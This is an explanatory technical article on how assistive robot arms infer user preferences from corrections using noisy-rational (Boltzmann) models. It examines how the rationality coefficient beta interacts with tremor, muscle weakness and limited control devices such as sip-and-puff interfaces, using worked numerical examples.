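# Noisy-rational models of corrections to robot arms from users with severe motor impairment

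## How a robot reads a correction as a noisy choice

An assistive robot arm is a motorised arm, usually on a powered wheelchair, that picks up, carries and holds things for a person with little use of their own arms and hands. Its designers cannot know how every owner will want every task done, so roboticists have looked for ways for the arm to learn this from its owner. One way is through corrections. When the arm does something wrong, the user steps in, and the robot adjusts both its motion and its estimate of what the user wants.

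Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee from a cabinet down to a table, and the user pushes the arm down because it is holding the cup too high. Under the usual control scheme, the arm gives way like a spring during the push and returns to its planned path when the user lets go, so the user has to push again, both on this trip and on the next. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argued in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that such pushes are often intentional and therefore informative, because someone who bothers to push the arm believes that the robot has the task wrong. A robot that learns from the push keeps the cup low for the rest of the trip, including over a second table where nobody corrected it.

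A correction here means any input by which a user changes what the robot is already doing, whether by pushing the arm or using a control device such as a joystick. This differs from steering, as when a person drives the arm by joystick all the way to a cup. During steering, the robot either has no plan to correct or is still inferring which object the person wants, so results about steering may not apply to corrections.

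### From a push to a cost

The robot describes a motion by a few measurements called features (Φ). *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses three features for an arm carrying a cup: the squared speed summed over the path, the distance between the cup and the table, and how far the cup intrudes on the space around a laptop. Each feature has a weight (θ) that represents how much the user cares about it. The cost of the motion, θᵀΦ, is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The robot can measure the features, but only the user knows the weights, so the robot tries to learn them.

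Because a push lasts only a moment and the features describe a whole path, Losey and colleagues bend the planned path in the direction of the push. The change spreads smoothly along the path, while the start and end stay fixed. The robot treats the bent path as the one the user intended and computes its features.

In a made-up example, the robot tracks only height and speed, and the user's weights are 0.8 for height and 0.6 for speed. A gentle nudge would give a path with height 3 and speed 1, at a cost of 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. A firm push would give a path with height 1 and speed 2, at a cost of 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2, so the firm push is better by 1. For a user who cared only about speed, with weights of 0 for height and 1 for speed, the nudge would be better by 1.

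### The Boltzmann rule

People do not reliably make the best correction. A push that should only bring the cup closer to the table can also tip it, as Losey and colleagues point out. Many learning methods therefore assume that the person picks good corrections more often than bad ones, according to this rule:

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

Here u is the correction and θ the user's weights. To turn the right-hand side into a probability, the robot divides it by the sum of the same expression over every correction that the person could have made, the choice set. Roboticists call this the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model, after a formula of the same shape in physics. The coefficient β, the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly choices favour low cost. With only the nudge and the firm push to choose from, and costs that differ by 1, the rule gives:

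| β | Chance of the better correction | Chance of the worse one | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 148 to 1 |

At β = 0 the person chooses a correction at random, and as β approaches infinity, the person almost always chooses the best one. The robot then uses Bayes' theorem to raise its belief in weights that would have made the observed correction likely. It learns nothing from a correction at β = 0, and a higher β makes each correction change its beliefs more.

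The meaning of β depends on the scale of the weights and the units of the features. Bobu and colleagues note that doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, so they fix the length of the weight vector at 1 before comparing values of β (0.8 and 0.6 in the example satisfy this). If one laboratory measures height in centimetres and another in metres, a β of 2 describes different behaviour in each.

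### Why an exponential?

Roboticists adopted this rule partly because psychologists and economists had long used rules of the same form. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a more principled reason, starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

Suppose a modeller knows only that a user's corrections cost ε more, on average, than the best available correction. Many probability distributions fit that fact. The modeller picks the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how spread out a distribution is, because any other choice would assume knowledge the modeller does not have. Maximising entropy under this constraint gives log p(u) = −β × cost(u) + a constant, which is the Boltzmann rule. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and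 a larger ε means a smaller β. In the example above, where the worse correction costs 1 extra, ε is the chance of picking it, which is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.38 at β = 0.5, 0.12 at β = 2 and 0.007 at β = 5.

The derivation is sound, but it assumes that the average error is all anyone knows about the person. For a user with a diagnosed impairment, this is often false. A therapist may know that the user's pushes always come out too light, or that the hand shakes at a steady rhythm. The principle of maximum entropy would then require the modeller to add those facts as constraints, and the resulting model would generally need more parameters than β.

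The model can also fail if the robot assumes the wrong choice set. For pushes, Jeon and colleagues assume the set contains every possible change in the arm's configuration, and they warn that a robot may learn the wrong thing if it is wrong about a choice set it cannot observe. If the user in the example is too weak for the firm push, the nudge is the only correction available. Its probability is 1 whatever the user's weights are, so it carries no information about how the user weighs height against speed, beyond the fact that the user intervened. A robot whose model includes both corrections will still infer that this user cares about speed and does not much mind a high cup. No value of β above 0 corrects this inference, because the error is in the list of options.

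In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) make a weaker assumption about the user. Drawing on 876 corrections from 120 people, they assume that each person preferred the corrected motion to the planned one, but not that it was the best motion the person could want. They also infer preferences from what the robot did before the correction, for instance by assuming that its behaviour looked worse and worse to the person as the correction approached. A single number still sets how noisy those preferences are.

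### The cost of effort

Pushing a robot is work, and most models of corrections include that. Bobu and colleagues write the full cost of a correction as

cost = θᵀΦ + λ‖u‖²

where ‖u‖² is the squared size of the push and λ, the effort weight, is how costly the model assumes a unit of squared push to be for the user. The term expresses the assumption that people would rather have the robot do the task unaided and will push only as much as they need to. Losey and colleagues remark that effort could count as one more feature; they write it separately to stress that the robot should not rely on human guidance. The combination of β with an effort penalty remains in use for steering too: *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), which concerns robots that infer a user's goal from control inputs, adopts a Boltzmann model with both and describes that kind of model as widely used.

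The value of λ matters a great deal when the user is weak. Suppose a push of size 1 lowers the cup all the way to the right height, a push of size u removes that fraction of the excess height, and the whole excess has a cost of 1 to the user. The total cost is then (1 − u) + λu², which is lowest at u = 1/(2λ). A user with λ = 0.5 should push all the way. A user with λ = 2, for whom pushing is four times as costly, should push a quarter of the way and stop, and this correction is perfectly rational. A robot that assumes λ = 0.5 for everybody can misread this push as a poor choice by someone with a low β, or as a good choice by someone who cares a quarter as much about the height of the cup.

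### Operating an arm with a severe impairment

Many of the intended users of these robot arms cannot push them at all. The likely users listed in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (Jain, 2019) include people with spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy, multiple sclerosis, cerebral palsy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. To correct a robot arm by hand, a person has to reach it while it moves, grip it or at least put a palm on it, and turn its joints against the stiffness of the controller. Someone whose arms are paralyzed cannot reach it, and someone with weak muscles may not be able to turn the joints. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) similarly points out that a non-disabled person can teach a robot a movement by demonstrating it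 with their own body, while many disabled people have only a control device that expresses one or two directions of movement at a time.

A hand-operated joystick is the most capable of the common devices, but it requires fairly fine finger control. A 3-axis model can command three directions at once. Jain shows a person with tetraplegia (impaired movement in all four limbs) from an injury low in the neck pressing a joystick's buttons with a cuff meant for holding cutlery. People who cannot manage a joystick may use a head array, a set of headrest switches pressed by moving the head, or a sip-and-puff device, a straw-like tube that turns changes in breath pressure into commands. Jain observes that the more severe the impairment, the more limited the device tends to be and the harder the arm is to operate.

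None of these devices can command the whole arm at once. Placing a gripper takes three numbers for position and three for orientation, and opening and closing it takes another. Manufacturers therefore divide the arm's movements into modes. The device controls a few movements in each mode, and the user switches modes to reach the rest. On the MICO, a research arm with six joints, Jain needed at least 3 modes for a 3-axis joystick and 6 for a sip-and-puff device. Eating is laborious even with a two-axis joystick. Losey, Jeon and colleagues describe a user cutting and spearing one piece of tofu. The user lines up the fork in one mode, tilts it in a second, lowers it in a third, goes back to the second to straighten it, and returns to the third to stab.

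With sip-and-puff, switching modes takes up much of the interaction. Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall tested one such set-up in *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*. A hard sip or hard puff changes the mode, while a soft puff moves the arm one way along the current dimension and a soft sip moves it the other way. Two people with spinal cord injuries used it to fetch a cup from a shelf. Without assistance, they made between 34 and 135 mode switches per attempt, roughly one every four seconds. They were steering the arm, but a user correcting it through the same device would also have to switch modes. If the device is in a sideways mode when the user sees that the cup is too high, the user must first switch to the vertical mode, and by then the arm may have carried the cup most of the way to the table. The robot receives a late, brief downward command, or none.

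### Three gaps between intention and input

Tremor is an involuntary, rhythmic, back-and-forth movement of part of the body. *Bedside clinical assessment of patients with common upper limb tremor*, a clinical review, adds that some tremors are less regular than this definition suggests. In the cup scene, a user with tremor means to press straight down, but the robot receives a downward push with a shake added. The push may be strong enough and point in the right direction on average, but point in a different direction at any single instant.

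*Definition and classification of negative motor signs in childhood*, a consensus document on childhood disorders, defines weakness as the inability to voluntarily produce the usual force in a muscle or turning force at a joint. Weakness is a major sign of spinal cord injury and inherited neuromuscular disease, according to *Robot-aided assessment of lower extremity functions*. A weak user may push in exactly the right direction and still move the cup only a quarter of the distance they wanted. Averaging repeated pushes does not remove the error, because every push falls short.

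Interface limits come from the device, which cannot express some corrections. A one-dimensional device, for example, has no single command for "down and a little to the left". Devices that offer a few discrete commands are also less precise than continuous ones such as joysticks, a trade-off that *Controlling a robotic arm for functional tasks using a wireless head-joystick* describes. The device can also register a different command from the one the user intended. A soft sip that comes out slightly too strong registers as a hard one, so the arm changes mode instead of lowering the cup, and the user's next sip may tilt it. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues describe such errors with an input distortion model, which gives the probability that the device registers one command when the user intended another. They separate noise caused by the person's body and mind from noise caused by the device's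 mechanism, though a single registered command is not enough to tell which kind produced it.

A Boltzmann model with fixed costs and a fixed choice set represents all of these problems in the same way. The correction has a higher cost than the best one would have had, and the only available adjustment is to lower β. Jain fitted β to people steering an arm towards objects, and intended it to account for low-dimensional devices, physical and cognitive impairments, obstacles and distractions together. Combining so many factors in one number raises the questions of whether a single β can represent tremor, weakness and the limits of the device, and how estimating β affects what the robot learns from corrections. The robot can estimate β once for each user from calibration data (a fitted value, β*) or afresh from every correction (β̂, the robot's "situational confidence" that it has understood).

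## How β sets the size of each update

Suppose a designer picks a value of β before the robot meets its user and never changes it. That value then controls how much the robot learns from every correction. To see how, take a robot that is choosing between two guesses about the user in the earlier example. Under guess A, the user cares about both height and speed, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Under guess B, the user cares only about speed. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of A against B after a correction equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable the correction is under A than under B. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

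new log-odds = old log-odds + log [P(u | A) / P(u | B)]

Now the user makes the firm push. Its cost is 1 lower than the nudge's under A and 1 higher under B, so at β = 2 its probability is 88% under A and 12% under B. The ratio of these probabilities is about 7.4, or e^2. For any β the ratio is e^β, so the correction shifts the log-odds by β times the cost difference of 1.

The result comes out this neatly because A and B mirror each other. In general the shift is

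β × [cost of u under B − cost of u under A] + log(Z_B / Z_A)

where Z is the sum over the choice set by which the robot divides to get a probability. The firm push happens to cost 2 under both guesses, so here all the evidence comes from Z, which depends on what the user could have done instead. If the user is too weak for one of the pushes that the robot counts, Z is wrong, and a larger β makes the resulting error larger.

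### Counting corrections

Certainty of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.94. If the robot starts from even odds and the cost difference is 1 per correction, it needs 2.94/β corrections, rounded up, to reach that certainty, provided that they all point the same way. Corrections often point in different directions, though. A user whose true β is 0.1 picks the better correction only 52.5% of the time, so nearly half of that user's corrections move the robot's belief in the wrong direction. On average, each correction adds 0.1 × (0.525 − 0.475), or 0.005, to the log-odds.

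| β | Corrections to reach 95% if all of them agree | Corrections for the average log-odds to reach 95% if the user errs as often as β implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | about 24 |
| 0.1 | 30 | about 590 |

The figure of 30 therefore describes a user who is much more reliable than the robot assumes. If the user really is as unreliable as the robot assumes, learning from corrections of this size is hopeless. For comparison, Losey and colleagues used an update rule that implicitly sets β to 1, and their simulated robot learned to carry a cup around a laptop after four corrections.

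Thirty corrections are a lot for a person who tires quickly. If the user makes two corrections per trip, the arm carries the cup badly for 15 trips. With a sip-and-puff device, each correction may also need a mode switch. At the pace Nejati Javaremi and colleagues recorded during steering, 30 switches take two minutes.

Fatigue also makes each correction less informative. In the earlier model of effort, the best push is 1/(2λ), so it halves if tiredness doubles the effort weight λ from 0.5 to 1. If half the push carries half the cost difference, a correction at β = 0.1 now shifts the log-odds by only 0.05. A user who becomes this tired after 15 corrections would need 44 in all. These numbers are illustrative, since real fatigue builds gradually, but a robot that learns slowly still tires its user, whose smaller corrections then slow its learning further.

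Adding up log-odds also assumes that the corrections are independent once the user's weights are known. Jeon and colleagues make this assumption when they multiply the probabilities of several pieces of feedback, and they warn that it fails in some settings. The assumption is doubtful for a weak user, whose pushes all fall short for the same reason. The robot would count 30 such pushes as 30 separate pieces of evidence, even though they repeat the same error. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) drops the assumption and has the robot reason about how several corrections relate to one another.

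### β as a learning rate

A robot arm usually has to compare more than two guesses, because each weight can take any value in a range. Losey and colleagues derived an update rule for this case, and Bobu and colleagues used a similar derivation. β does not appear in either version of the simple rule, but it is easy to restore.

The robot starts with a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped belief centred on its current weights θ. The variance α expresses how far the user's real weights may lie from that guess. The robot then needs the probability of the correction under any candidate weights θ̃, and here the sum over all possible corrections is too slow to compute while someone is pushing the arm. Both groups use Laplace's method, which estimates the sum from the costs of motions close to the planned one. This gives

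P(u | θ̃) ≈ exp(−β × [θ̃ᵀ(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned) + λ‖u‖²])

Multiplying this by the prior and taking the logarithm leaves two terms that depend on θ̃:

−β θ̃ᵀ(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned) − ‖θ̃ − θ‖² / (2α)

One rewards weights that make the corrected motion cheaper than the planned one, and the other penalises moving far from the current guess. The effort term has dropped out because it is the same for all weights. Setting the slope to zero gives the most probable new weights:

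θ' = θ − αβ(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

Suppose the robot's current weight on height is 0.1, α is 0.4, and a push lowers the height feature from 0.8 to 0.3. At β = 2, the weight rises by 0.4 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.4, to 0.5. At β = 0.5 it rises to 0.2, and at β = 0.1 only to 0.12. In machine learning terms, the product αβ is the learning rate, the number that scales every update.

The factor α describes how little the robot knows about this user's wishes, and β describes how reliably the user acts on them. The step depends only on the product of α and β, so a designer who tunes a learning rate until the robot behaves well makes an unstated assumption about the user's reliability. Losey and colleagues, for instance, chose α in one simulation so that the first update matched that of a slower, more exact method.

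Under this rule, weakness and a low β can compound each other. The earlier user with λ = 2 pushes a quarter as far as the one with λ = 0.5, so the features change by about a quarter as much, and so the weights do too. If the designer also lowers β because this user's corrections look poor, the update shrinks further. To learn equally from both users, the robot would need a β four times higher for the weaker one.

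β also cannot change the direction of a step. If a push meant only to lower the cup also tips it, the robot changes its weights for both height and tilt, and a lower β shrinks both changes. Losey and colleagues address this with a separate rule that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. The rule assumes that people mean to correct one feature at a time, which may suit a device that controls one direction at a time better than pushing the robot arm by hand.

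### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal β

Watching a user's corrections cannot separate β from θ, because the Boltzmann rule contains them only as a product. A user who makes the firm push 88% of the time could have weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and a β of 2, or weights of 1.6 and 1.2 and a β of 1. No amount of such data can distinguish a person who cares moderately and acts precisely from one who cares intensely and has trouble acting.

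The same problem appears wherever researchers use this rule. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), on inferring players' goals in competitive games, points out that a highly rational player with little at stake looks just like an irrational one with a lot at stake. Wang and Fitzgerald divide the difference in value between two motions by an assumed noise level. Doubling both the noise level and the values changes nothing, so the noise level has no absolute meaning either.

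This ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Doubling all the weights does not change which motion has the lowest cost, so a robot that only needs to plan a motion can use the product βθ. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), which studies a planner that learns people's costs from their choices, also uses this product and concludes that not knowing β does not matter as long as people are somewhat rational. The ambiguity matters when a designer wants to compare users, reuse weights learned through a joystick for a sip-and-puff device, or set the size of the next update.

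Bobu and colleagues' remedy, fixing the length of θ at 1, assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. A person with steady hands who is nearly indifferent to how the cup travels will get a low β, and so will a person with a tremor who cares a great deal. A low β obtained this way is therefore weak evidence of a motor problem.

With the effort term included, doubling θ and halving β leaves predictions unchanged only if λ doubles too. If the designer treats λ as known, how hard people push gives information about β, but any error in λ causes an error in β. For users with muscle weakness, λ is one of the quantities the designer is least likely to know.

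The other remedy is calibration, in which the designer gives the user a task with a known goal, such as lowering the cup to a marked line, and finds the β that best predicts what the user does. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β requires a known goal, and the usual practice is to skip the estimate and set β to 1. The best-fitting β makes the model's expected cost equal to the user's actual cost. If a user makes the better of two corrections in 15 of 20 trials, and the two differ in cost by 1, the odds are 3 to 1 and the fitted β is log 3, or about 1.1.

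Twenty such trials give only a rough estimate of β. The margin of error on that 1.1 is about 1 in either direction. A user at the low end of that range would need about 30 corrections, and a user at the high end would need 2. A user who got all 20 right would have a fitted β of infinity. Each trial is also a correction the user has to make, so a person who tires quickly may be exhausted before the robot has begun to learn about the coffee.

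Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, got much closer to the true β, with an average error of about 0.05. They used 20 pieces of calibration feedback from simulated people, five for each of four known goals. But the simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule exactly. The method also assumes that a person will adopt an assigned goal as their own, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult to arrange.

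### What happens when β is wrong

The same work contains the most direct tests of a wrongly set β. The robot had to learn which coloured tiles a person wanted it to cross on a 10-by-10 grid. People could teach it by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or stopping it partway. Ghosal and colleagues generated five pieces of feedback from simulated people with various true values of β, then compared a robot that assumed β = 1 with one that used a fitted value and one that knew the true value. They scored each robot by regret, which is 0 if it does as well as it would knowing the person's wishes and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

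When the simulated people were much noisier than the default β implied, the default robot did significantly worse, while the fitted robot nearly matched the one given the true β. When the people were more reliable than the default implied, the default robot's regret hardly increased. Overestimating β therefore did more harm than underestimating it, and Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side.

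The cup example illustrates their explanation. If a user who cares about height gives the nudge by mistake, a robot that assumes β = 5 assigns that nudge a probability of only 0.7% for such a user. This one slip therefore raises the probability it assigns to the user caring only about speed from 50% to 99.3%. At β = 0.5, the same slip raises it to only 62%. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a suboptimal choice under the true weights shrinks at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the user never slips, the true weights remain among the best explanations at any β, so a low β reduces the robot's confidence but does not lead it to the wrong weights.

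That reassurance may not extend to robot arms. The argument for a low β assumes a uniform prior, which treats all possible weights as equally likely. Even weak evidence can then set the direction of the robot's estimate of θ, and since planning ignores the length of θ, a small shift in the right direction is enough to produce the right route. An arm that is already carrying a cup starts instead from the weights behind its current plan. With a low β, each push changes those weights only slightly, so the cup stays too high until the user has pushed many more times. Consistent with this, Ghosal and colleagues found that when the default β was too low, the robot's weights were further from the true ones, even though its routes were about as good.

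Underestimating β also reduced learning when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, people were very bad at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very good at comparisons (β = 10). A robot that assumed β = 1 for both misjudged which was worth requesting, so it learned less.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases, which are not Boltzmann noise, and found that fitting β made up for some biases but not others. For people who were both short-sighted and overly focused on extreme outcomes, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for a robot that knew the biases exactly. For people who were too optimistic about where their moves would lead, fitting β did not help. Their best-fitting β varied a good deal from one goal to another, so calibration on one task was a poor guide to the next. A user whose device works well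 in one direction and badly in another could pose the same problem.

*Human irrationality* (2021) had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about some of the same biases. For robots that assumed Boltzmann choices, having the wrong model did far more harm than the biases themselves would have done. But those robots used a fixed β of 10, which treats people as very reliable. Part of the harm probably came from overestimating β, which fitting it would reduce. The rest would remain at any β, as the optimists show.

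Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people aged 21 to 58. Each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons across five known goals, and the robot fitted β on four of the goals before trying to learn the fifth. The demonstrations were deliberately hard because the controls ran at six steps a second and the marker kept sliding whenever the person failed to press a key in time. Fitting β improved learning from these demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered nearly perfectly. The gain was clearest when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The study was small and used keyboard control, without a robot arm or corrections. Still, the awkward interface made the default β a bad assumption even for people with no reported impairment.

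More recently, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They tested four values of β, from random behaviour to optimal, pairing each demonstrator's true value with each value the robot might assume. They ran every combination 30 times on a grid, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. Slightly underestimating β generally worked better than overestimating it, and with very little data the robot did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than they really were. This is relevant to users who can manage only a few corrections, because they also leave the robot with very little data, although this result too comes from demonstrations rather than corrections.

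Jeon and colleagues examined a different rationality coefficient, β₀, which describes how sensibly a person chooses the *type* of feedback to give. In their simulation, a person could either correct a robot near a patch of lava or switch it off. A robot can learn from this choice. If the person switched it off when a correction was available, perhaps every correction would have led through the lava. They varied the robot's assumed β₀ from 0 to 10 and averaged the results over 50 sets of preferences. When people's true β₀ was 2.5 or more, a wrong assumption changed the robot's beliefs very little. But when it was 0, meaning the choice of type carried no information, assuming a higher value badly distorted the robot's beliefs and raised its regret.

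A user who can reach a stop button but cannot push the arm is close to that worst case. Pressing the button shows that something was wrong, but not that the user considered correcting the arm and decided against it. If the robot treats the lack of a push as a deliberate choice, it will infer a preference from a physical limit.

A robot can limit the harm of overestimating β without knowing its true value. The survey of learning from human feedback describes a model in which people follow the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and choose completely at random otherwise. With two options, this keeps the probability of either choice between 5% and 95%, so one correction can never move the robot from even odds past 19 to 1, however high β is. This cap helps with occasional gross errors, such as a soft sip that registers as a hard one, but not with a user whose every push falls short.

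A designer can also let β vary from one piece of feedback to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes altering β when training language models on people's preferences between outputs, so that judgments probably distorted by bias count for less. Bobu and colleagues make a similar adjustment for robot arms by estimating a new β̂ from each push.

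## How a robot estimates its confidence in a single correction

Someone who only wants the cup lower has no reason to push it sideways. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this observation to estimate β̂ from one push, and Bobu and colleagues developed the method further in their 2020 paper. The robot compares the push it received with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the user pushed much harder than that, they probably wanted to change something else, so the robot learns less from the push.

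The method was designed for robots with missing features, not for users with motor impairments. In the 2018 paper's opening example, a woman pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the arm closer to the table. A robot with a fixed β infers that she wants the arm low, and lowers it. A robot using the new method accounts for the fact that pushing an arm away is an inefficient way to lower it, so it changes the weight on height only slightly.

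In principle, the robot could use Bayes' theorem to update its beliefs about θ and β together. Bobu and colleagues did this for full demonstrations, using a grid of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, but only after the person had finished demonstrating. There is no time to do this during a correction, so the robot estimates β̂ first and then uses it to update θ.

### Measuring wasted effort

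The robot first bends its planned path in the direction of the push, as before:

bent path = planned path + μA⁻¹ũ

Here ũ contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros at every other moment. A⁻¹ spreads the push over neighbouring moments, and μ sets how far the path bends.

Next, the robot uses a standard optimisation program to search for u*, the smallest push that would have given the path exactly the same features. Bobu and colleagues warn that the program can return a poor answer if it starts from a bad guess.

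To get from u* to β̂, they assume that the user first decides what features the path should have and then looks for an easy push that will produce them. All pushes that produce the same features have the same task cost θᵀΦ, so that cost cancels and only effort remains. Laplace's method again replaces the sum over possible pushes, and the log-probability of the observed push becomes

(k/2) log β − βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + a constant

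where k is the number of components in the push. Raising β makes wasted effort less probable, which lowers the second term. But it also concentrates the probability around the best push, so a push that lands close to it becomes more probable, which is why the first term rises. Setting the slope to zero gives the estimate:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

β̂ is the value of β at which the model's expected excess effort equals the excess effort the robot has just observed. The 2018 version omits λ from the formula, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1.

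The formula no longer contains the user's weights, which makes it fast to compute, but β̂ therefore measures something narrower than β did in the original Boltzmann rule. It reflects only effort that changes nothing the robot measures. Suppose a user means to push straight down with 2 newtons (N) and a jerk of the arm makes it 3 N. The cup ends up too low, yet β̂ is infinite, because no smaller push would have lowered it that far. A weak push that falls short of the intended height also gets an infinite β̂ if it is perfectly straight.

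### Four pushes

The numbers in this example are made up. The push u has three components (forward, sideways and vertical), so k = 3. In the real experiments, u was a set of torques on the arm's joints. The effort weight λ is 1, and height is the robot's only feature. Only the vertical force changes the height, so u* is the downward part of the push, and the wasted effort is the square of the sideways part.

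| Push | Down | Sideways | Wasted effort | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hand | 2 N | 0.2 N | 0.04 | 37.5 |
| Hand with tremor | 2 N | 1 N | 1 | 1.5 |
| Device that can push only along this slanted line | 2 N | 1 N | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weak push along the same slanted line | 0.5 N | 0.25 N | 0.0625 | 24 |

The person with tremor and the person with the limited device get the same β̂ for different reasons. The person with tremor meant to push straight down and missed, while the other could push along only one line and did the best they could by choosing the right direction on it. Joysticks and sip-and-puff devices impose similar limits, but a designer would first have to convert each command into an equivalent push to use the formula with them. Bobu and colleagues tested only pushes by hand.

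The device user gets a low β̂ because the search for u* covers every possible push, including those the device cannot make. If the search is restricted to the device's own line, the smallest push with the same effect is the push itself, so the wasted effort is zero and the formula divides by zero. A designer can keep β̂ finite by assuming in advance that very high values of β are unlikely. But every push along the line would still get the same maximum β̂, whether the user meant it or not, so the designer could no longer use β̂ to tell good corrections from bad ones.

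The weak push points in the same direction as the one from the limited device, but its β̂ is 16 times as high. The formula squares the force, so a push at a quarter of the strength wastes a sixteenth as much effort. Weak pushes therefore get high reliability estimates just because they are weak. If the device user pushed twice as hard in the same direction, β̂ would fall from 1.5 to about 0.4.

For a user with tremor, β̂ depends heavily on when the robot reads the push, so the same person with the same tremor and the same wish can look very reliable or very unreliable. In the 2020 implementation, the robot reads the push at one instant and then ignores further readings until it has updated its path. If tremor makes the sideways force vary smoothly between 1 N to the left and 1 N to the right while the user presses down, that force is below 0.2 N about 13% of the time. Roughly one reading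 in eight would therefore give a β̂ of at least 37.5, as for the steady hand, while half of the readings would give a β̂ below 3.

### Turning β̂ into an update

To interpret a β̂ of 1.5, the robot has to compare it with the values typical of well-explained and poorly explained corrections. Bobu and colleagues collected such values by asking 12 people to correct a particular feature while an arm carried a cup. They knew which feature each person was trying to correct, so they could compute β̂ with that feature in the robot's model and label the correction well explained, or compute it without the feature and label the correction poorly explained. They then fitted a chi-squared distribution, a curve for positive numbers with a long right tail, to the β̂ values in each group. For each new push, the robot applies Bayes' theorem to these two curves, starting from even odds, to get the probability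 P that the push is well explained.

The new weights are then

θ' = θ − αw(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

This is the earlier update rule with β set to 1 and an extra factor w, which lies between 0 and 1. Writing ΔΦ for the change in the features, the factor is

w = P·exp(−θ'ᵀΔΦ) / [P·exp(−θ'ᵀΔΦ) + (1 − P)·(ν/π)^(k/2)·exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)]

The expression multiplied by P describes how well the user's preferences would account for the change in the features, and the one multiplied by 1 − P describes how well an accident would. Bobu and colleagues model accidents as random scatter around the planned features, and ν sets how narrow the scatter is. Because θ' appears on both sides, the robot has to solve for it numerically.

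If P is 1, then w is 1 and the robot makes the full update, as it would if it treated every correction as reliable. If P is 0, then w is 0 and the weights don't change. The designer has to choose ν carefully, because the accident term vanishes when ν is extremely small or extremely large, and the robot then learns fully from every correction. Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to set ν.

β̂ affects the step only through P, unlike β in the simpler rule. β̂ can shrink the full update but not enlarge it, so a high β̂ cannot make up for a weak user's small effect on the features.

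The four pushes illustrate this with the values used earlier, which were a current weight of 0.1 on height, α = 0.4, and a downward push of 2 N that lowers the height feature by 0.5. The full update would raise the weight by 0.2. Suppose the calibration data contain equal numbers of well-explained and poorly explained corrections overall, but the ratio of well to poorly explained is 19 to 1 for β̂ near 37.5, 9 to 1 near 24, and 1 to 4 near 1.5. P is then 95%, 90% and 20%, respectively. Setting ν equal to π keeps the arithmetic simple.

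| Push | β̂ | P | w | Rise in the weight on height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hand | 37.5 | 95% | 0.98 | 0.196 |
| Hand with tremor | 1.5 | 20% | 0.37 | 0.075 |
| Limited device | 1.5 | 20% | 0.37 | 0.075 |
| Weak push | 24 | 90% | 0.91 | 0.045 |

The robot assigns almost full confidence to the weak push but still learns the least from it, because the push changed the height by only a quarter as much. Overrating weak pushes is therefore fairly harmless in this example, but the user needs four or five of them to make the same correction as one push from a steady hand.

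But a weaker user does not necessarily have a smaller tremor. Someone who presses down with 0.5 N while the hand shakes sideways with 1 N also gets a β̂ of 1.5, but w is only 0.21, because random scatter explains a small change in height better than a large one. The weight rises by about 0.01, roughly a nineteenth of the increase with the steady hand.

Calibrating the robot on the person who will use it would help some of these users. If the device user's deliberate corrections usually have a β̂ of 1.5, the curve for well-explained corrections should peak there. Their poorly explained corrections may have the same β̂, since the device always pushes along the same line. That value is then equally likely under either explanation, so P stays at 50%. Even so, w rises to 0.71 and the weight on height goes up by 0.14, nearly twice as much as under the calibration from other people.

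### The assumed cost of effort

Halving λ doubles β̂, since λ is in the denominator. Bobu and colleagues point out that this scaling does not matter as long as the robot uses the same λ during calibration and afterwards. Every β̂ in the calibration data would double too, so the probabilities would be the same.

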